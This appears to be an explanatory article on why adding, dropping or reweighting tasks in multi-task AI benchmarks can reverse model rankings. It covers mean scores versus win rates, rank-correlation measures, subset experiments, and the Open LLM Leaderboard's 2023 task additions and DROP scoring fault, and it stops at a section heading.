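# Ranking reversals when tasks are added to multi-task AI benchmarks

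## How a new task can change the order of two models

A multi-task benchmark is a set of tests that researchers use to compare AI models in a single ranking. Each test, called a task, produces one score per model, such as the share of school maths problems the model solves or the share of medical exam questions it answers correctly. The tasks together form a suite, and a formula turns each model's scores on the suite into a place on a leaderboard. Adding a task to the suite can cause a ranking reversal, in which a model falls below another that it used to lead, even though neither model has changed.

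Suppose model A averages 72 points over four tasks and model B averages 70. The organisers add a fifth task, on which A scores 40 and B scores 55. A's average drops to 65.6 and B's to 67, so B now leads, even though A's average on the original four tasks is still 2 points higher.

### When one task is enough

If A leads B by an average of g points over n tasks, its total lead over the suite is n × g points. In the example that is 4 × 2 = 8. On the new task B beats A by d points, which shrinks the total lead by d. The new averages divide both models' totals by the same number, n + 1, and the division cannot affect their order. B therefore overtakes A exactly when

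d > n × g

A led B by 8 points in total over the first four tasks, but B scored 15 points more than A on the fifth and moved ahead. If B had scored 48 on that task instead of 55, the two models would have tied, and if it had scored 47, A would have stayed ahead.

The same average lead is harder to reverse in a longer suite, because B's margin on the added task must exceed n × g. On a scale from 0 to 100, no margin can exceed 100 points, so no single added task can reverse the order once n × g reaches 100. For example, a 2-point lead over the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, amounts to 114 points, so no single added task can reverse it. Several added tasks can still do so if B's margins on them, minus any margins in A's favour, sum to more than 114 points. Adding a task on which A is ahead never puts B in front, which is a simple case of what voting theorists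 call reinforcement.

Leads at the top of real leaderboards are often small. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), part of Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), ranked 22 language models by their mean score on five tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674. The gap is 0.005, so a sixth task would have swapped them if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about five times that, or 2.5 percentage points, higher on it. (Because the published means are rounded, the exact threshold is between 2 and 3 points.) Margins of this size already occur within the suite. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the model in fourth place overall scored 4.1 points more than the model in third. Llama 3.1 405B, in eighth place with 0.618, would have had to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by more than 30 points on the sixth task to pass it.

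Organisers also replace tasks, which slightly changes the calculation. If they drop a task on which A led by a points and add one on which B leads by d, B overtakes A when a + d > n × g. If the two models scored the same on the dropped task, a is 0 and the condition is d > n × g, the same as when a task is added without dropping another.

In all of these cases, the models stay fixed and the suite changes. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to the opposite case, in which the suite stays fixed and a developer trains a model on the test data. If models are ranked by average score, the model's gains across tasks must add up to at least the number of tasks times its gap to the leader's average. A model that rises this way has itself changed, so its rise is not a ranking reversal in the sense used here.

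### From a table of scores to a ranking

Behind every leaderboard of this kind stands a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. An aggregation rule takes the table and returns an order. The most common rule is the mean score:

mean score of A = (A's score on task 1 + … + A's score on task n) / n

A second rule ignores the size of the scores and counts victories. On each task one works out the share of the other models that A beats, and then averages these shares:

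win rate of A on a task = number of other models that A beats / (m − 1), where m is the number of models

mean win rate of A = (A's win rate on task 1 + … + A's win rate on task n) / n

Some published versions of the mean win rate divide by m instead of m − 1, and some count a comparison of the model with itself, but they all produce the same order when there are no ties. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls a benchmark cardinal if its rule uses the models' scores and ordinal if its rule uses only their ranking on each task. The mean score is a cardinal rule, and the mean win rate is an ordinal one.

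Benchmark designers moved from the mean score to the mean win rate because scores on different tasks do not share a scale. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had to combine multiple-choice accuracy with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference text. They called averaging such different metrics "dubious semantically" and chose the mean win rate. *HELM Capabilities* later returned to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, reports both a win rate and a score relative to a fixed baseline, because a win rate also hides the size of the differences between models.

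A new task can change the order of two models under the mean score but not under the mean win rate. Suppose A's four original scores are 80, 75, 70 and 63, and B's are 76, 72, 68 and 64. The means are 72 and 70, as before. If no other models are compared, A wins three of the four tasks. B then wins the fifth task by 15 points, which gives it the higher mean score. A still has the higher mean win rate because it has won three of the five tasks, and the size of B's margin doesn't affect the win rate.

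Reversals still happen under the mean win rate, and the condition has the same form because this rule also averages over tasks. If A's mean win rate exceeds B's by G, a new task reverses the pair when B's win rate on it exceeds A's by more than n × G. But other models now affect the margin. With five models, B's win rate on the new task exceeds A's by 1/4 if B ranks just above A, and by 1 if B comes first and A last.

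### Adding a task, adding a model, changing a weight

A leaderboard can also reorder two models after changes that involve no new task, and discussions of unstable rankings often run these together.

Adding a model can reorder the existing models when they are ranked by mean win rate, but not when they are ranked by mean score, because their mean scores stay the same. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) compare model A, which scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks, with model B, which scores 12, 12 and 8. B ranks first because it wins two of the three tasks. If model C is added with scores of 9, 9 and 9, A beats it on every task but B loses to it on the last, so A and B tie with a mean win rate of two thirds. Adding a fourth model with the same scores as C puts A ahead of B, 7/9 to 6/9. In the HELM results that Perlitz and colleagues analysed,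 the top two models also changed places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a weaker model from the same developer as one of them.

Rescaling a task means expressing the same results in different units. WildBench, the dialogue task in *HELM Capabilities*, yields scores from 1 to 10, which Xu and colleagues mapped onto the range from 0 to 1 before averaging. This conversion reduces a half-point difference to about 0.056. Without it, a model half a point ahead on WildBench would have ranked above a model that led by 0.1 on each of the four other tasks. Rescaling does not affect the mean win rate, because it does not change the order of the models on the task.

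Reweighting changes a task's share of the result, and organisers can do it without setting explicit weights, for example by grouping datasets. Perlitz and colleagues imagine two models that score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 on four datasets, which is a tie under either rule. If the organisers merge the first two datasets into one task, the first model has one win and the second has two. Some leaderboards reweight routinely. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes weights that fall automatically as a task stops separating the top scorers, so the order of two models could change even if the list of tasks stays the same.

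| Change | Can it reverse two existing models under the mean score? | Under the mean win rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a task | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a third model | No | Yes |
| Rescaling one task | Yes | No |
| Reweighting one task | Yes | Yes |

Adding a task to a mean score changes the weight of every task. Each of the n old tasks drops from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), and the new task rises from 0 to 1/(n + 1). If the new task has weight w and the old tasks share the rest equally, A's lead is (1 − w) × g − w × d, where g is A's mean lead on the old tasks and d is B's lead on the new one. The lead reaches zero at w = g / (g + d). In the opening example this turning point is 2/17, or about 12 percent, but equal weighting gives the fifth task 20 percent. With a weight of 10 percent, A would have stayed ahead by 68.8 to 68.5. An equal weight of 1/(n + 1) exceeds the turning point when d > n × g, the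 same condition as before. Organisers who add a task and keep the same formula are therefore also setting the new task's weight at 1/(n + 1), whether or not they considered it.

Conversely, Zhang and Hardt consider replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels, which has the same effect as giving the task a smaller weight. Every model drops to chance on the affected items, so the differences between models shrink in proportion. Once all the labels are random, the task has no influence on the ranking.

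### Tasks as voters

Several researchers, including Zhang and Hardt, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task's ballot is either a set of scores or a ranking of the models, and the aggregation rule is the voting system. Adding a task is like adding a voter, adding a model is like adding a candidate, and reweighting a task is like changing how much one voter's ballot counts.

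The comparison lets researchers apply two centuries of work on voting systems to leaderboards. For example, the mean win rate is a rescaled form of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century rule that gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. On a benchmark, a model gets one point on each task for every model it beats. Dividing its total by n × (m − 1), for n tasks and m models, gives its mean win rate, so without ties the two rules always rank models in the same order, as Gordienko and colleagues note.

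If a benchmark is compared to an election, the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Extra voters can legitimately change who wins, and a new task can legitimately reverse the order of two models because it adds information about both. It is more troubling when a new candidate changes the order of two others, which violates a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the law settles who may vote before anyone counts the ballots, whereas benchmark organisers choose the tasks themselves, often knowing how the leading models will score. Whether the new order deserves more trust than the old one therefore depends on why they chose the new task.

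### Measuring how far a ranking moves

A reversal involves one pair of models. Researchers describe a new task's effect on a whole leaderboard by comparing the rankings before and after adding the task. The table below adds three models to the opening example.

| Model | Mean on four tasks | Score on new task | Mean on five tasks | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 40 | 65.6 | 1 | 3 |
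| B | 70 | 55 | 67.0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 66 | 68 | 66.4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 61 | 50 | 58.8 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 58 | 70 | 60.4 | 5 | 4 |

Five models form ten pairs. Three pairs have changed order (A and B, A and C, D and E), so the pair disagreement rate is 3/10, or 0.3. The rate is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones.

Rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. With 7 agreements and 3 disagreements, it is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Without ties, the pair disagreement rate is (1 − Kendall's tau) / 2. Zhang and Hardt use the letter tau for the disagreement rate itself, which can mislead readers who expect Kendall's tau. A tau of 0.1 in their paper means that the rankings nearly coincide, while a Kendall's tau of 0.1 means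 that they are only weakly correlated.

Spearman's rho is calculated from how many places each model moved. Here the five models moved 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 places, and the squares of these moves sum to 8. For m models, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (m × (m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Because the moves are squared, one long move lowers rho more than several short moves that add up to the same distance.

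The maximum rank change (MRC) depends only on the model that moved furthest. Model A fell two places, and the longest possible fall among five models is four, so the MRC is 2/4 = 0.5.

These figures can differ greatly on a long leaderboard. If the first of 100 models drops to last place and the rest keep their order, the MRC is 1, the highest possible value, but only 2 percent of the pairs change order. If only the first two models swap, the leaderboard has a new winner, but Kendall's tau is still 0.9996. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that the top places, where most readers look, have stayed the same.

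### Why suites grow

Many tasks are added because existing ones are saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to distinguish the models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of its standard error to get a ratio, R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

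The figure of 29 depends partly on a modelling choice. The noise estimate uses the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, to keep very large test sets from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class out of five, although Spearman's rho between the two versions of the index was 0.92. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore better established than the number that are saturated. Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated. The share was 42.9 percent among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months and 54.5 percent among those older than 60 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues recommend, among other things, that designers refresh test sets and set rules in advance for revising or retiring them.

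Saturation also makes a suite's ranking easier to overturn. If A and B average 92 and 91.5 on four tasks near the ceiling, A's total lead is 2 points. The gap between them on a difficult new task, where scores vary widely, can easily exceed that, so the new task may determine the order at the top almost alone. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the general tendency of plain averaging to give more influence to tasks with more room for improvement. An organiser who adds a hard task because the old ones no longer separate the leading models should expect reversals among them.

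A second reason is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. It inflates scores, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports documented cases in models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. If one of two models has seen more of the test, part of its lead is spurious, and a fresh task that reverses the pair may be correcting the ranking. To limit contamination, LiveBench's makers update the suite monthly with recent problems. Other benchmarks keep their test items secret, but secrecy does not obviously keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though the comparison is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

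New tasks of this sort usually differ from the old ones in more than difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of deliberately difficult expert questions) have different aims and do not fit on a single scale of difficulty, so a model that led on the old task may not lead on the new one.

Organisers also add tasks because a suite leaves out abilities that matter to its users. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists "broad coverage and recognition of incompleteness" among the principles behind HELM, which in effect commits it to adding more tasks. *HELM Lite* added medicine, law and translation, which the original HELM had not covered. GPT-4 led the overall ranking and was best on the legal task, but GPT-4 Turbo was best on the medical task, and Palmyra X V3, a much smaller model, was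 best on translation.

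## Re-ranking models on subsets of tasks, from SuperGLUE to 2026

Researchers can test how much a ranking depends on its tasks by leaving some tasks out of an existing suite and ranking the same models again. If two models swap places between the smaller suite and the full one, adding the omitted tasks to the smaller suite would have reversed their order.

### SuperGLUE: six winners from four tasks

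Mostafa Dehghani, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google ran an early experiment of this kind for *The Benchmark Lottery*. They used the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. For each combination of tasks, they averaged each model's scores, ranked the models and looked at the top of the list.

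There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. The 70 resulting suites had six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three or top five places. The number of orders makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because even a swap of third and fourth place by a tenth of a point counts as a new top three. The six different winners are stronger evidence of instability, although the count doesn't show how often each of them won. The other 49 of the 55 models didn't come first in any of the suites.

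Rankings on single tasks differed more. Six of the eight tasks had different winners, and the ranking on one task had an average Kendall's tau of 0.648 with the ranking on all eight. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings order about 18% of model pairs differently, or roughly 260 of the 1,485 pairs among 55 models. Each task makes up an eighth of the full score, so its agreement with the other seven must be somewhat lower.

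An appendix lists the top five architectures from a smaller group for a sample of task combinations. Some combinations contain others, so the list also shows how adding a task affects the top five.

| Tasks | Top five, in order |
|---|---|
| WSC | Universal, Switch, Adaptive Softmax, Weighted, Vanilla |
| WSC + MultiRC | Switch, Universal, Adaptive Softmax, MoE, Weighted |
| RTE, WiC, WSC | Switch, MoE, Adaptive Softmax, Universal, Vanilla |
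| RTE, WiC, WSC + COPA | Switch, MoE, Adaptive Softmax, Vanilla, Universal |
| BoolQ, COPA | MoE, Switch, Adaptive Softmax, Vanilla, Universal |
| BoolQ, COPA + MultiRC, WiC | MoE, Switch, Adaptive Softmax, Vanilla, Universal |
| All eight | Switch, MoE, Adaptive Softmax, Vanilla, Universal |

Adding MultiRC to WSC puts the Switch Transformer ahead of the Universal Transformer. Adding COPA to a suite of three tasks swaps fourth and fifth place. Adding two tasks to BoolQ and COPA leaves the top five unchanged, but adding the remaining four then swaps first and second place. Dehghani and colleagues chose these combinations of tasks to show how much the order can vary, so they are little evidence of how often it does. Three weak architectures did not reach the top five in any of the combinations, and Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that suites are good at filtering out models that do poorly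 on most tasks.

### One task that decides the winner

The same paper includes a more direct test, using results from Long Range Arena, a suite for Transformer variants that process long inputs. On the five tasks analysed, BigBird ranks first, the standard Transformer second and Longformer third. Without the path-finding task, which tests spatial reasoning, the Transformer ranks ahead of BigBird. Adding that task to the other four therefore moves BigBird into first place.

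ListOps has a larger effect. Without it, the Sparse Transformer ranks first, Performer second and BigBird third. With it, BigBird ranks first and the other two drop out of the top three. BigBird is not among the three best models on ListOps, but it overtakes the Sparse Transformer and Performer because it outscores each of them there by more than four times its average deficit to that model on the other tasks. This is the condition d > n × g from the previous section. Leaving out either the text classification task or the retrieval task does not change the top three.

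Dehghani and colleagues evaluated 32 image models on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. Twelve different models ranked first on at least one task, and 20 ranked first on at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks. There are nine times as many pairs as single tasks, which gives more chances for a new winner to appear, so the higher count does not mean that pairs give less stable results. Counts of distinct winners are comparable only between experiments with similar numbers of subsets. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings on one task and on the full suite was about 0.60, close to the SuperGLUE figure, but it was negative for some image tasks, so models that did well on those tasks tended to do badly overall.

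### Changing the mix of questions

A suite can also keep its sources and change how many questions it takes from each. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a pool of 54 existing benchmarks with each item labeled by subject, required skill and whether it is specific to a culture. In the 2026 revision of the paper, BenchHub's developers drew test sets of 1,000 items in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the subject proportions of two well-known evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated each draw 100 times and ranked 15 open-weight models on the results.

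A model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.39 points on average in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest shifts for any one model were 4.95 and 7.25 points. These figures alone do not imply reversals, because a mix with more easy questions raises every model's score. Ranks are better evidence, and the developers tested whether each model's rank over the 100 draws differed between each pair of mixes. With 15 models and six pairs, there were 90 comparisons per language. The difference was statistically significant in 48 of them in English (53.3 percent) and 49 in Korean (54.4 percent). However, a hundred draws are enough to detect a shift of a fraction of a place, so a significant difference may be too small to matter to someone choosing a model.

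This experiment reweights subjects already in the pool and adds no task. An added task would matter because subjects rank models differently. BenchHub reports that 31 of 105 model pairs (29.5 percent) change order between science questions and questions on art and sports. An organiser who adds art and sports to a science suite is therefore combining two rankings that disagree on those pairs.

### From five tasks to twenty-two

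Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026), in *fNIRSAtlas*, traced how a ranking settles as a suite grows. Their models classify brain activity rather than process language, using near-infrared measurements of blood oxygen to tell, for instance, whether a person is doing mental arithmetic or resting. For this analysis they used 22 of the suite's 23 tasks, because two share some recordings. They ranked ten models by average place across the tasks, an ordinal rule equivalent to the Borda count when there are no ties.

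For every size from 2 to 22 tasks, they took all possible subsets, or a random 1,000 if there were more, and compared each subset's ranking with the full one. With five tasks, the median Spearman's rho was 0.92, but the middle 95 percent of subsets ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Among ten models, a rho of 0.92 means that a model typically moves a little over one place, and 0.67 means that it moves more than two. An organiser who picked five of these tasks at random could therefore get a ranking close to the full one or a rather misleading one, without knowing which.

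Five of the 22 tasks make up an earlier suite, BenchNIRS. The ranking of the ten models on those five had a rho of 0.78 with the ranking on all 22, which is within the range for random subsets but well below their median. This is a useful check on the random draws because it approximates the field's move from the older suite to the larger one, although Mäkelä and Ruotsalo ran all ten models themselves rather than comparing two published leaderboards.

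They also counted how many pairs of models a standard significance test could separate. With five tasks, the test separated a median of 2 of the 45 pairs, and with all 22 tasks it separated 15. So most of the pairs that could still change places were ones the test had never separated, and two thirds of all pairs were not separated even on the full suite.

### Similar tasks, different rankings

An added task can change a ranking even if its content is similar to that of an existing task. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. For two pairs of tasks with similar content, taken from two different benchmarks, the rankings agreed only weakly, with tau-b (a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties) at 0.29 and 0.24. Without ties, these values would mean that about 16 and 17 of the 45 model pairs were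 in opposite orders. For the first pair of tasks, models moved by up to five places.

Across all 253 pairs of tasks, similarity in content correlated at 0.516 with agreement in rankings, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Berriche and colleagues attribute the two weak agreements largely to scoring conventions, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit. A new task can therefore reverse the ranking of models because its organisers score answers differently, even when it tests the same skill.

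Ten models are too few to estimate such values precisely. Kendall's tau between two unrelated rankings of ten models has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and both results are within little more than one standard deviation of zero. Berriche and colleagues also report that a single component explains 95.25 percent of the variance in the audit's scores, which they take as a sign that most tasks measure the same general strength. This is hard to reconcile with the weak agreement between rankings. They standardised the columns of a table with 23 tasks and ten models. If each column held one model's scores, the component may mainly reflect which tasks are easy for every model, which would not affect how the models rank.

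### A sampling model of reversals

In these experiments, models with similar scores often swap places, though less often as the number of tasks grows, and models with very different scores mostly keep their order. A simple statistical model accounts for this. Suppose organisers draw n tasks at random from a large population of possible tasks. For two models A and B, A's advantage on a task is its score minus B's, and this advantage has mean d and standard deviation s over the population. If d is positive, A is better on average, so the right order is A above B.

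The average advantage over n independent tasks has the same mean d, but its standard deviation is only s/√n, because high and low values partly cancel. If this average is roughly normally distributed, the probability that the suite puts A first is

P(right order) = Φ(d × √n / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an advantage of d = 1 point with s = 5, the probability is 0.69 with 6 tasks, 0.84 with 24 and 0.98 with 100. To reach 0.95, an organiser needs 68 tasks. Halving d multiplies that number by four, to 271, while with d = 3 eight tasks are enough.

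A standard deviation s of 5 points is realistic for language models. Among pairs of models in BenchHub within 5 points of each other overall, the median gap in English was 1.24 points, but the median pair differed by an average of 4.70 points within a subject. If the differences are roughly normal, that suggests an s between 5 and 6. Part of s is measurement error. On a task with 100 items, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points. In an MMLU example from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), the results of 15 models on abstract algebra overlap so closely that their order carries no information.

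The two leading models in fNIRSAtlas are a small neural network, fNIRSNet23, and a classical linear method. Averaged over the 22 tasks, the network scores 0.99 points higher, and this advantage has a standard deviation of 1.8 points across tasks. The formula gives a probability of 0.89 that five random tasks would put the network first. But 22 tasks determine the average advantage, d, only to within about 0.8 points either way at 95 percent confidence, and the probability ranges from 0.59 at the low end to 0.99 at the high end.

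Under the model, the chance that the next task reverses the order of two equally good models (d = 0) is arctan(1/√n)/π. That is 12 percent when a suite grows from 6 tasks to 7, 6 percent from 24 to 25, and 3 percent from 100 to 101, so n must quadruple to halve the chance. The formula applies to the mean score. A later section covers Colombo and colleagues' comparison of different aggregation rules as tasks are added.

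### When tasks are not independent

The calculation assumes that every task is a separate random draw. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, argues that this is rarely true because tasks in one suite often share data sources, design choices or evaluation procedures. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this format favours Transformers, which can compare the texts directly. Adding another task in the same format repeats that advantage and does little to test whether it holds in other formats.

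The model can also account for correlation between tasks. If A's advantages on any two tasks have a correlation of r, then n tasks are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a weak correlation of r = 0.1, this number stays below 10 no matter how many tasks the suite has. The table again uses d = 1 and s = 5.

| Number of tasks | Probability of the right order, independent tasks | With a correlation of 0.1 |
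|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Going from 24 to 100 correlated tasks barely improves the ranking, but it makes the ranking look more settled because each additional task of the same type is less likely to change it. A ranking's stability as similar tasks are added is therefore poor evidence that it would hold on another type of task. For agent leaderboards, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), discussed in a later section, separates the sources of variance to find out when more tasks help.

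Dependence can make the simple formula either understate or overstate how much the average varies. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes two cases for the items within a benchmark, and the same reasoning applies to tasks. If several items come from the same source, such as one software project, they may share features that shift their results together, and the average then varies more than the formula predicts. But if organisers always keep the same mix of sources, say two mathematics tasks and two coding tasks, differences between the sources no longer add to the variation between versions of the suite, so the average varies less.

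The larger difficulty is that "right order" in the model means the order over all possible tasks, and no list of all possible tasks exists. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo could include only public datasets, and they excluded recordings of sleep, driving and gaming to keep the tasks comparable. The probability of 0.89 therefore refers to further tasks of the kind they included, and it may not apply to classifying brain activity in drivers.

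### What removing tasks cannot show

Subset experiments understate the effect of new tasks because the smaller suite is part of the larger one. If n tasks are drawn at random from a suite of N, the typical gap between a model's average on the subset and its average on the full suite is √(1 − n/N) times the typical gap between its subset average and its average over the whole population of tasks. This factor is 0.71 for four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and 0.88 for five of the 22 in fNIRSAtlas. When n equals N, the two rankings are identical, however unreliable both may be. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* avoids the overlap by setting aside ten of MMLU's 57 subjects and using the other 47 to predict a range of ranks for each model on a subject outside those 47.

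Random subsets are also a poor guide to how deliberately selected tasks will rank models. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small sets of tasks that preserve a full ranking, to save computation. Among 112 time-series datasets, its best method found five whose ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.95 with the full one. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, deliberate selection was hardly better than chance. Where selection works, five chosen tasks can be more representative than five random ones usually are, but organisers with a different aim can just as easily end up with less representative tasks.

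Organisers who extend a suite usually have a different aim, such as replacing saturated tasks. Examples in *The Benchmark Lottery* include SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that received a second version, and ImageNet, an image-recognition test that received several variants to check models' robustness. These additions did not come from the same population as the original tasks.

Adding tasks can change a ranking much more than any subset of the old tasks would suggest. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on each of six existing tasks. Every subset of the six puts A first, so a subset experiment would find the order stable. If the organisers then add harder tasks on which B is better by 3 points each, the models tie after two new tasks and B leads after three.

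## The Open LLM Leaderboard: three tasks added in 2023, all replaced in 2024

In the subset experiments, researchers assembled smaller suites after the fact, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard's suite changed while the ranking was live and had a large audience. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened the leaderboard in 2023 because its researchers had found it almost impossible to reproduce the scores that other developers published. It ran each submitted model itself on the same questions in the same order, using the Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, and ranked the models by mean score. Hugging Face added three tasks to the original four in November 2023 and replaced all seven in June 2024.

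### From four tasks to seven

The original tasks were all multiple-choice: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible next step in a sequence of actions), MMLU, and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods). In *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, the maintainer Clémentine Fourrier (posting as clefourrier, 2023) wrote that these tasks measured mostly knowledge and some reasoning, and announced three harder additions. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. DROP's questions about Wikipedia paragraphs require counting, sorting or arithmetic. On GSM8K and DROP, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, so the organisers also need rules for when to stop the model and how to recognise a correct answer.

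Hugging Face ran more than 2,000 models on the new tasks, so it could compare the same models before and after the change. Each old task's weight in the average fell from 1/4 to 1/7, and the three new tasks together made up 3/7 (43 percent). In *Average Column*, a user named DaytonaPhil called the leaderboard's average statistically invalid. A maintainer replied that the tasks do differ in number of items, but that the team wanted to average over capabilities and so counted each task as one block.

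A model that led a rival by an average of 3 points on the original four tasks had a total lead of 12 points, so the rival could pass it by averaging more than 4 points higher on the three new tasks.

According to clefourrier, the ranking of pretrained models, which have had only general training on large amounts of text, hardly changed. Among fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a smaller, selected dataset, many of those with at least 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed places. Models tuned to follow instructions or trained by reinforcement learning, which she described separately, moved little, except that the Hermes models fell and the Beluga and Trurl models rose. The announcement contains no rank correlation or count of reversals, so the size of the change is hard to judge. One user later recalled that adding WinoGrande and GSM8K had severely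 rearranged the top places and that many of the former leaders never returned to the top.

### Why fine-tuned models might move more

Fourrier said of the pretrained models that good models stay good whatever the test. This fits the sampling model in the previous section, where models with very different average scores rarely swap places. Pretrained models differ widely in size and training data, so the gaps between them tend to be large. Many fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their last stage of training. If the averages of two fine-tuned models differ by 0.3 points over four tasks, their total gap is 1.2 points, and the gap on almost any new task can exceed that. For two pretrained models whose averages differ by 8 points, the total gap is 32 points.

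Selection may have widened the difference. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for a developer to make twenty versions of a model, check them on the four public tasks and submit the best, whereas few developers can afford to pretrain a large model twenty times. Part of the chosen version's lead is then due to luck or a close fit to those four tasks, and the lead will tend to shrink on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Hugging Face later found that some fine-tuning datasets included material from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, which would have inflated scores on those two tasks.

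The threshold of 13 billion parameters may reflect the difficulty of the new tasks. If small models solve very few maths problems however their developers tune them, GSM8K can barely separate them, whereas the same tuning could noticeably change a larger model's score. All of these explanations are plausible, but Hugging Face published no test of them. The DROP scores, which made up a seventh of the average and turned out to be wrong, may also have distorted the rankings that Fourrier described.

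### How the DROP scorer rejected correct answers

About three weeks after adding the tasks, the maintainers described the problem in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive*. They had plotted pretrained models' DROP scores against their averages on the original four tasks. They expected models with higher averages to score higher on DROP too, but only a small number did. All the others scored below 10 out of 100.

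The score in question, F1, compares the words in a model's output with the words in the reference answer. Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before comparing the model's output with the reference answer, the scoring code normalises both, for example by removing punctuation and writing all numbers in the same form. Suppose the reference answer is 10, and the model writes 10, a blank line and then the start of a new passage about a census. The code converts the reference to "10.0". It splits the output at separators such as spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treats "10" and the next word, "Passage", as one piece and leaves it unconverted because it isn't a number. A later step separates the two words, but the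 output then contains "10" where the reference has "10.0", so the correct answer scores 0.

The model went on to write about a census because the harness stopped it only at the first full stop. Each prompt began with a few worked examples, and a model that continued the pattern answered the question and then started inventing the next passage. In the replies to Fourrier's announcement, a user described the same behaviour in Mistral 7B, which answered the dataset's first question correctly and then added a sentence about a basketball team.

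Fixing the number conversion alone would not have been enough, because extra words also lower F1. In the census example, seven different words remain after normalisation, and only one belongs to the answer. Precision would be 1/7 and recall 1, so a correct answer would get an F1 of 0.25.

The stopping rule also treated a decimal point as the end of a sentence, so a model about to write 12.25 was stopped after 12. A team from Zeno, which makes software for exploring model outputs, examined five models and found that none had correctly answered any question with a decimal answer. They also found that high-quality models that wrote long outputs had lower scores, as would be expected if the better models were following the pattern of the prompt more closely and losing points for it.

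Hugging Face tested the diagnosis by cutting the existing outputs at the first line break and scoring what remained. The new scores agreed closely with the models' results on the other tasks. The repair was only partial, because it could not restore the missing part of a decimal number. In 10 percent of cases the model had begun a decimal answer correctly before the harness stopped it, and 40 percent of the other outputs ended in a number that might have been incomplete. Counting the normalisation failures as well, the maintainers estimated that they would have to rerun more than half of the examples.

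That would have taken a lot of computation. The November update had used eight years of GPU time, a large part of it for DROP. (Fourrier's announcement had put the total at one year, which agrees with this figure if she was counting time on the leaderboard's eight-GPU machine.) The harness also followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so the faults lay in the benchmark's own method, and someone would have to write a new version. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists the original four tasks plus WinoGrande and GSM8K.

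### A 14-billion-parameter model passes a 180-billion-parameter one
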